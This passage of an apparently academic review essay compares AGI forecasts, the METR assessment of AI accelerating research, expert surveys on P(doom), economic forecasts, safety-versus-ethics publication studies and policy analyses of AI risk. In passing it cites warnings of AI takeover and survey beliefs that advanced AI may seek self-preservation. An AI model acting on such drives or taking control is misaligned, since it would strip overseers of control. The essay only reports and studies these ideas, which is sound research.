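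Usage logs do not show abilities that nobody has tried to use. Anthropic found that stretches of work in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, while METR estimated at the time that the model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The first figure is the agent's running time and the second is a person's working time, so they are not directly comparable. Still, Anthropic concludes that people were giving its models less autonomy than the models could handle. Low autonomy in the logs may therefore reflect users' caution, which can disappear without a new model, as it did in OpenAI's legal department.

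## Forecasts and surveys of experts

Many people who want governments to prepare for a future system expect it soon. Someone who didn't expect it until 2080 could reasonably leave the matter to later governments. Beliefs about how quickly AI's effects will follow also matter. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capability may rise quickly but think its effects will take decades, so an early date for AGI would give them less reason to change their priorities than it would give MIRI's readers.

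### What forecasters expected in late 2026

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, sharply shortened its estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Three other prominent statements came in the same month. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave odds on "minimal AGI", according to the news site Digg; The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains the term. Ege Erdil of Mechanize gave a longer estimate in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next". Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, according to Forbes Australia.

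| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI: an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
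| Erdil | An intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |

These are six different events. The first requires excellence in only one field, so a system with uneven abilities could reach it. Legg's standard requires a lower level of performance across a wider range of tasks. He would count a system as minimal AGI if it passed tests of all typical human cognitive tasks and teams of people with full access to it could not find a weak point after months of searching. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive before or after minimal AGI.

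Legg also uses the term "full AGI", which covers exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory. In an earlier interview, he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. His co-founder Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" for something closer to the full version, and Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis expects it in two to three years. Both men expect "AGI" soon, but their forecasts for full AGI may differ by several years.

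The clearest real disagreement is between Erdil and the AI Futures Project. Both describe AI that is better than the best human experts, but Erdil gives it a lower probability by a later date. Some of that gap could come from wording, because his forecast requires that the AI result from an intelligence explosion. Christiano's warning is about harm, so it depends on more than capability. He gave no number for "high", which might mean 10% to one listener and 60% to another.

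The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. The group wants such a slowdown, and if it persuaded governments to bring one about, the forecasts would be impossible to grade.

Other claims are too vague to compare. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

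Surveys used to give much later dates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047. The median date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. In a 2025 survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

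Expected timelines have clearly shortened, since some of the same people now predict general AI sooner than they once did. But subtracting 2027 from 2047 doesn't measure the change, because 2047 is the median forecast of thousands of researchers, while the newer forecasts come from a few well-known people who chose to speak.

### The evidence for 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its mind mainly because of one investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the company. They reviewed computing power, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about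 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which is close to 2^0.8. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then projected a superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running. Using employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Their full model, which includes AI's effect on its own development, gave a median of February 2027 when fitted to the 1.7 figure, and a later date when they also assumed a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

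The methods roughly agree, but they share inputs. Most use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and METR's estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Treating 1.4 the same way would give an AI speed-up of about 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Still, METR had unusual access, and its researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. This is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one company, but poor evidence for forecasting a particular year.

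Lifland and colleagues conclude that it is now urgent to pause or "pace" frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Besides their timeline, this conclusion depends on their beliefs that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. A reader who accepted the 2027 date but thought alignment was going well might want to speed up development.

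### Track records

The AI Futures Project has made forecasts that can be checked. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. That is a respectable result for such a specific scenario, though the forecasters graded their own predictions.

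Their dates have also moved a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. The big revision came less than three months later. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a surprise of that size suggests that the earlier ranges were too narrow, and the November ranges may be too.

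Legg's record is odd in the opposite way. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* traces his forecast of even odds of AGI by 2028 back to 2011, and he has kept to it through fifteen years of upheaval in the field. Being right would be impressive, but it would be limited evidence of skill because so many people have guessed so many dates. He also works for a company that is trying to build AGI.

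### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts on the beliefs behind their views of risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The survey defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

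Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The "controllable tool" cluster also wanted AGI sooner than the other cluster did. The two clusters resemble the current-system and future-system framings, although both include beliefs about future AI.

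The camps overlap more than their names imply. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. Field also identified the camps from the most strongly correlated statements, which makes them look more distinct.

Timing plays some part. About 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and this belief was associated with several of the others. But Field asked when people wanted AGI, not when they expected it, so the survey can't show how much expecting it sooner would change their priorities.

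Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) For "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 58% had at most heard of the term, and 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem. Respondents who knew about scalable oversight were much less likely to think that we can always turn AI off (15% against 41%).

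Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, and the sample includes safety researchers, who are concerned about AI and read about it as part of their job. Some 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory, so gaps in vocabulary extended beyond safety terms.

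Field ran a small randomised experiment, which is a better way to find out whether information changes minds. Each participant read one of four short texts: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning about technology in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, or, as a control, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the statements before and after reading. They found Russell's text the most convincing, and concern rose slightly overall, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect.

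Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the study was likely to detect an effect only if a text moved opinion by roughly half a point to a full point on a five-point scale. Few short texts move experts that far. The result rules out large changes in opinion but not modest ones, and the study did not test the effect of spending a week with the safety literature.

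### Disagreement about economic effects

Karger and colleagues asked a more varied group of people more precise questions. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and participants took eight hours on average to complete it. Only 3% of the experts they invited finished it, and two of the economists were from the study's "well-known" group.

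Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it could do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Coding agents have already made the slow scenario look too slow for software, though that scenario also covered robots and required AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person.

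Every group's median forecast for annual US GDP growth to 2030 was between 2.4% and 2.5%, barely above the recent rate. Even assuming rapid progress, economists expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050, while AI experts (the company staff and policy researchers together) expected 5.3%. Economists said they were cautious mostly because they expected adoption to be slow, as it was for electricity and personal computers.

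Karger and colleagues then worked out where the differences in the forecasts came from. Participants gave low, middle and high estimates, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, inferred another for the slow and moderate scenarios combined, and pooled the curves. If *Y* is the outcome and *S* the scenario, the total variance is

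Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is how far apart the scenarios' average outcomes are. The researchers split each term again, into people's own uncertainty and differences between people. For economists, this gave four shares:

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
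|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about effects at a given level of AI | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about those effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts is uncertainty. Nearly all the disagreement is about what capable AI would do to the economy. By contrast, the economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about the AI, not the economics.

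Economists disagree widely about the pace of AI progress, with the middle half giving the slow scenario probabilities ranging from 17% to 60%. This disagreement accounts for only 0.3% of the variance in their GDP forecasts because they expect similar growth in every scenario. Which scenario comes true matters far more to someone worried about loss of control. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those two is coming can be counted as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people can both choose "rapid" and imagine quite different machines, but they think this had limited influence.

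They also asked which of six policies the United States should adopt:

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| "Manhattan Project" to accelerate AI | 34.6% | 55.8% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
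| Tax on heavy AI electricity use | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Federal job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

(The paper's text gives economists' support for the Manhattan Project as 55.8%, but its chart gives that figure to the AI experts.)

The public was four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, although the two groups made similar forecasts. Economists expected the guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any other policy on the list, but still opposed it. Beliefs about what AI will do therefore explain only part of what people want done about it. The list doesn't include a pause, a licensing scheme or a safety test, so the study doesn't show whether the same is true of the policies on which the two framings differ most.

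### Chains of reasoning

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the sources of disagreement in what people had already said. They used language models to break down the opinions of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to March 2026, into 1,943 conclusions and their premises. Each premise was one of five types: a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They then used the models to pair optimists with pessimists and find the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the two settled everything else.

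On existential risk, 40% of the roots were causal claims, 26% were forecasts and 11% were values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. On jobs, nearly half of the roots were forecasts, and most of the argument was about whether new work will replace the old as it has before. This fits Karger's finding, since it is a forecast about the economy rather than AI's capability.

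Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion app, said that such products reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but he questioned whether comfort from a machine is the same kind of good as comfort from a person. This part of the sample was small, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, better usage data would settle less of this argument than people who study present harms might hope.

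Podcast guests are an even less representative sample than survey volunteers, and people don't always give their real reasons in public. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and had no reservations about 196. This supports the extraction, but not the later step of deciding which disagreements were roots. The pairs can also match a remark from 2018 with one from 2026, so some apparent disagreement between people may only reflect when they spoke.

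Koçak and colleagues think that research and critical tests can narrow disputes about causes, and that forecasts will converge as evidence comes in. An earlier project, which also traced a dispute between experts to their causal models and forecasts, gives reason for doubt. After months of structured argument, the opposing experts were almost as far apart as when they began.

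## Studies of research papers, news and policy texts

Most experts on AI risk write for colleagues who share their interests, and few spend months in structured argument with their opponents. Officials and journalists draw on whatever reaches them. Several groups of researchers have analysed research papers, news and policy texts to find out who uses which framing and whether the two sides engage with each other. The largest studies compare AI safety research, which tries to make advanced systems reliable and keep them under human control, with AI ethics research, which examines bias, accountability and other social effects of AI.

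### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged to be mainly about one of the two fields. They counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords and pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords. The two groups were almost the same size, and just under 10% of papers were mixed.

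They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. 83.1% of the links joined people in the same field.

The method makes some of this separation inevitable. Two people who write a paper together both get their labels partly from that paper, so co-authors tend to match even if neither cares about the boundary. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes this built-in match, so the test can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from the labeling method. A fairer method would label each co-author in a pair using only the papers they wrote without the other.

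The figure also doesn't separate out the network's largest group, the 51% of authors who were mixed by the keyword count, meaning they had worked on both sides to some extent. The percentages for safety authors (73.5% of links within their field), ethics authors (68.2%) and everyone (83.1%) fit together exactly if the network has only two groups. For every link across the divide, there would be about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83.1%, would be within a field. Roytburg and Miller can't simply have left the mixed authors out, because then there would be no links across the divide. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author had shared a paper, its keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have assigned mixed authors to the side they leaned towards.

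Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields is fragile, because 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers run through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, fewer than the 21.5% they expected by chance. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers was lower still, at 15.0%, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

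### Whether papers engage with the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) searched 3,555 papers for signs that AI ethics and AI safety researchers read and answer each other's work, even if they don't write papers together. They sorted the papers by origin instead of by keyword. The ethics papers are everything published at the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they extended an earlier collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

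A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Classing each score as high or low gives four types of paper.

| Type | What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Neither engages with the other field nor combines their concerns | 96.0% | 94.8% |
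| Compartmentalised coexistence | Connects the two sets of concerns but leaves the other field's arguments alone | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Engages with the other field and combines their concerns | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | Engages with the other field in order to reject its framing | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the scores, and at first their agreement with the model was modest (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not independent. They also checked only 100 of the papers in the disengaged group. Even if they found no errors, the group's error rate could still be 3%, which would mean about 100 papers were wrongly classed as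 disengaged, compared with the 163 found in the other three groups. At that error rate, more than 90% of all papers would still be disengaged.

It is harder to say whether 95.4% is unusual. A paper on detecting outliers in data need not discuss racial bias, and most papers in any field don't cover most of the neighbouring fields. Without a comparison, such as how often fairness researchers discuss privacy research, the figure shows only that researchers in these fields rarely discuss each other's work, not that they are avoiding it.

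Open hostility is also rare in these papers. Only 32 are confrontational, and 26 of those come from ethics. Some argue that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Others argue that talk of future threats hides harms that are already happening. The public dispute is more hostile, but much of it takes place on social media and forums, which the study leaves out.

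Ethics and safety papers cover different topics, and the differences partly match the two framings. Ethics papers deal with facial recognition, racial disparities, working conditions and people's inability to challenge automated decisions. Safety papers deal with catastrophic risks, hidden backdoors, self-improving agents and collusion between AI systems. Only safety papers include attempts to imagine the world after AGI.

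Ethics and safety researchers both worry about opaque models, misleading benchmarks, poorly documented training data and weak governance, but they often have different goals in addressing these problems. Ethics researchers want explanations that a person affected by a decision can act on, while safety researchers want to understand a model's internal workings so that they can monitor and control it. On governance, ethics researchers mostly ask who is liable when a system causes harm, while safety researchers ask how to make the system reliable.

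The fields meet most often over human values, and much less over how to build AI that acts on them. Roughly three in ten bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, and a similar share deal with training models on human preferences. Among disengaged papers, the share is about one in ten for each topic. Bridging papers use a safety method to answer an ethical question, such as whose values a model should learn. Confrontational papers question whether any single target can represent values that people dispute. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers deals with robustness against attacks, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

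### Why safety and ethics match the framings only roughly

The division between safety and ethics research does not match the division between future-system and current-system framings, as Roytburg and Miller's keyword lists show. The safety list includes "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "human feedback", which all concern chatbots that people already use. They also told their language model to accept, as an example of a safety paper, one on making language models less likely to generate harmful content. Someone who has never written about a future system can therefore count as a safety researcher. When papers are sorted by conference instead, a paper on extinction counts as ethics if it appears at an ethics conference.

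Much of the ethics literature is about narrow systems already in use, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, rather than general AI or generative models. Critics of these systems and people who study superintelligence disagree partly because they are studying different things, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how either group would govern a general model.

Many writers also do not specify which kind of AI they mean. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that sorts risks from AI into a common set of categories, drew on 74 documents. Of these, 27 did not make the type of AI explicit, 13 concerned large language models, ten generative AI, eight general-purpose AI and four AGI. Anyone sorting the vague documents by framing has to guess the framing from the risks they mention, so it would be circular to conclude that the framing had determined the risks.

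### Opinion pieces and manifestos

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion pieces mainly about AI in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. In 31 of these, the core argument concerned a short-term risk, meaning a concrete, present-day problem. In 11, it concerned a long-term risk, meaning a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence. The other 32 made no central argument about risk.

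Articles became much more frequent after the release of ChatGPT, and those on short-term risks increased the most. During the same period, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, and warnings of extinction were in the news around the world. If those warnings had been pushing present harms out of the Swedish debate, articles on short-term risks would probably have increased less than the others. But the numbers are small, and nobody can know how many articles on present harms would have appeared without the warnings.

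Ten of the eleven articles on long-term risk had an academic author. None came from a politician, a campaigning organisation or a computer scientist, and one mathematician wrote four of them. In a small country, a few people can write most of the articles that frame general AI as a future system. A member of the research team had also co-written an article in the debate, with a headline that translates as "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems". The team disclosed this and had someone else classify the article.

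In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) closely read three manifestos: MIRI's *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants affected communities to help decide what researchers build and to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat AI's course as almost fixed unless people adopt one remedy: a global halt for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and community-led research for DAIR. They think such stories narrow the policies governments consider.

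"Fixed" is too strong a word for this, because a warning that disaster will follow unless governments act implies that governments can act. One text also can't represent a whole group. If Oldenburg and Papyshev had chosen Aguirre's essay to represent people who fear extinction, they would have found that he wants to keep developing powerful tools and ban only a particular combination of properties. Their study describes three texts, and they acknowledge that they can't explain how these ideas reach policymakers.

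Including Andreessen is still useful, because he is as interested in future AI as MIRI is but wants the opposite policy. People who start from a future system favor caution only if they also believe the system would be dangerous.

### Definitions and risks in policy texts

For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed two groups of AI researchers, of 98 and 86 people, and analysed published policy documents. They found the difference that Maas cites between researchers' technical definitions of AI and policymakers' comparisons with people. They worried that regulators who define AI by comparison with people might overlook ordinary software. City employees in an earlier study, for example, did not regard automatic licence-plate readers as AI.

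Generative models have since weakened this argument. A definition based on whether software can write or converse like a person now covers products on sale, although it would still exclude the licence-plate reader. To test whether definitions affect regulation at all, researchers would have to compare the rules in documents that use each kind of definition.

More recent studies count the risks that policy texts mention. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. It sorted every risk in those reports into the categories of *The AI risk repository* and compared the results with the research documents behind the repository.

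| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

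The research documents are in the repository because they list risks, whereas a state committee may spend most of its report on schools or economic growth, so one would expect the reports to mention every risk less often. The two risks that they mention much more often, unequal performance and lack of transparency, are therefore especially informative. The difference in purpose is also unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 48% and zero.

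The state reports belong nearer the current-system end of the range, but few discuss environmental damage or the concentration of power, which also concern ethics researchers. Migineishvili and colleagues complain that committees often treat bias as a fault in a model that a risk assessment can catch, when it may originate in policing or housing. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, before AI agents broke into real companies, and later ones may differ.

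The pattern in federal texts is less clear. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains AGORA, an archive of laws and other documents about AI. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed 684 federal documents from AGORA, dated January 2020 to January 2026. They used a language model to judge whether each document covered each of the repository's 24 risks and in how much detail. Robustness, security and governance failures received the most attention. Environmental harm, the devaluation of human work and risks from interactions between AI systems received very little.

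Neither framing predicts which topics federal documents cover and which they neglect. The documents neglect both environmental harm, which is a present problem, and interacting agents, which are largely a newer one. People worried about a hospital's chatbot and people worried about superintelligence would both want robust and secure systems, so attention to those topics doesn't show which system the officials had in mind.

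These counts measure what documents discuss, which can differ greatly from what the law requires. The 684 documents include proposals as well as enacted laws, and for nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it describe clear measures against it. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as those on discrimination or fraud. Present harms are more likely than future ones to fall under existing law, so the archive probably understates how well the government covers present harms. The coding was also tested only lightly, because the wider project compared language models with human experts on just six documents before applying the best model to the archive.

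*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a more detailed method that could solve some of these problems. It has a separate record for each provision, with the exact wording, who must comply and any threshold, and it records a risk only where a specific passage supports it. Researchers could use this kind of data to compare duties instead of mentions.

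### The distraction argument

The distraction argument is a causal claim, so counts of topics alone can't settle it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus on laws for future AI.
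2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They reject most of the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 level, but they think ChatGPT explains the rise more simply than warnings of extinction do. Executives in many industries influence policy, usually while playing down the dangers of their products. AI companies also talk about current systems. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline.

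The second premise isn't necessarily true either, because more money for AI could pay for work on both kinds of risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, although they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause, so they have a stake in the answer, as do many of the critics.

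Their reconstruction combines claims that one could test separately. It would be more useful to divide the argument into four steps: some resource is limited, concern about catastrophe uses it up, people would otherwise have spent it on present harms, and those harms are worse as a result. The third step is the hardest to establish, because a newspaper article on extinction might have replaced one on biased hiring software or one on football. The answer could also differ between public attention, funding, expertise and legislation.

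The most data is available on public attention. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of Google searches from 2022 and 2023, which found that interest in AI ethics organisations and their leading advocates mostly held steady or rose after warnings of extinction became prominent. In a statistical model of the same data, more interest in existential risk went with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely because a single product launch can prompt both. Searches also measure curiosity, not what people think governments should do first. Experiments such as Hoes and Gilardi's can test that more directly by controlling what people read.

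Several organisations working on present harms continued to receive large grants in 2023, some larger than before, which rules out a sudden collapse in their funding. This evidence can't show whether the grants would otherwise have been larger, and it covers only a few American foundations that already supported such work. Nobody has traced whether new donors, universities or government research agencies chose catastrophic risk over present harms.

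Hardly any research tests whether expertise has shifted, either because people who could have worked on bias or surveillance moved to catastrophic risk or because government bodies hired one kind of specialist in place of another. The co-authorship data show that many researchers write on both sides, but not whether anyone changed direction. Counts of papers also can't show what a person would otherwise have studied. A researcher who trains models to resist attacks, for example, may never have been likely to investigate housing algorithms. A better test would follow individual careers and job advertisements over time.

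Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. The state reports strongly support Swoboda and colleagues, since a committee that never mentions AI pursuing its own goals almost certainly didn't let that risk dominate its work. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry, so a strong corporate presence doesn't always lead to discussion of rogue AI.

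The British AI Safety Summit of 2023 fits the distraction argument better, because it concentrated on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, just as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. That explains the choice of topic, but diplomats' time is also limited. Even when both subjects have laws, one can displace part of the other. Detecting this would require measuring the hours legislators spend on each subject, the strength of the resulting duties and the staff available to enforce them.

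Most of this evidence predates 2025. Warnings about loss of control have since become much more prominent, and real break-ins by AI agents now support them, so an effect that was small in 2023 may be larger now. Data on resources also can't settle how to handle a trade-off, because people disagree about the risk of extinction. Someone who puts it at 10% would accept a considerable loss of attention to other harms, while someone who puts it near zero would object to any loss.

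## Experiments on how descriptions of AI change public opinion

The distraction argument is partly about individuals. It implies that someone who reads about AI causing extinction will then worry less about, say, biased hiring software. Researchers can't test this by counting articles and searches, because people choose what they read, and someone who reads about superintelligence may have been worried already.

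### What random assignment adds

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, knowledge of AI and all other traits, even those nobody measured. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference. The estimated effect is the average answer of people who read the text minus the average answer of those who didn't.

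*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 33% raised their estimate of the risk and 7% lowered it. The talk probably caused much of this change, since few people revise such an estimate within an hour for no reason. But the audience had chosen to come, about half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The survey also had no comparison group, such as people who answered the same questions before and after an unrelated talk, so it can't show how much of the change came from Soares's argument.

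### Catastrophe and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of distraction in individuals. It reports three experiments, run from February to June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

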